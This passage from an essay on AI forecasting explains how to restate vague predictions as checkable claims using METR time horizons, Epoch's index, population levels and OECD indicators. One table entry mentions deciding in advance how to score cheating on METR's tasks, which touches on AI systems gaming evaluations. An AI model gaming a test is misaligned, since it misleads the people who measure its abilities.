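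The indicators are most useful for thinking about jobs. The OECD proposes comparing the levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached to find the gaps. Suppose a warehouse job requires level 3 in vision and level 4 in manipulation, and AI is at level 3 in vision but only level 2 in manipulation. The obstacle is then handling objects, and higher exam scores would not remove it.

### Restating "four grade levels in three years"

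No formula converts grades into hours, index points or levels. A forecaster who expects AI to rise "four grade levels in three years" has to decide what people could observe if that happened, then make a new claim about it.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good model because it specified the tasks (METR's software tasks), the success rate (50%) and the date (the end of 2026). Cotra's median forecast was that AI would complete tasks that take people 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The November reading, about a work week, was at the upper end of that range, so the forecast was somewhat too low. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its set of tasks since the forecast.

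A three-year forecast in hours soon exceeds the task lengths that the test can measure. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, 40 hours would grow to about 1,400 hours in three years, or roughly two-thirds of a work year. Doubling every 3.6 months would give about 41,000 hours, or 20 work years. *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend in the same way to a work year of 2,000 hours, but it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting the line. Nobody is likely to time many people on tasks that last years, so a forecaster should choose an earlier date or a higher success rate.

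Each of these illustrative claims could turn out to be wrong, which is what makes it worth checking:

| Scale | A claim that someone could check | What the forecaster should settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | By the end of 2027, the best public model will have an 80% horizon of 20 to 60 hours | Which set of tasks counts, and how to score cheating |
| Epoch's index | By the end of 2029, one model will be at least 15 points above GPT-6 Astra in both math and software | What happens if new benchmarks change the older scores |
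| Population levels | By the end of 2029, a model will answer half of a new set of level-3 reasoning questions | Who will test the questions on people |
| OECD indicators | The OECD will rate the systems of 2029 at level 4 or higher in vision | What happens if the OECD changes the scale or publishes no rating |

The range for METR's scale comes from projecting the estimated 80% horizon of five hours forward 13 months at the slower and faster doubling rates. The claim about population levels would be the hardest to check properly, because only one person in 1,000 can answer a level-3 question. A sample of 10,000 people would include about ten who could.

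A forecast in school grades can still be checked if the system is weak enough. For a small model that runs on a phone and now has a grade-equivalent score of 6.8, a forecaster could predict a score of 10.8 by the end of 2029. The forecaster would have to specify the test series and its norm table.
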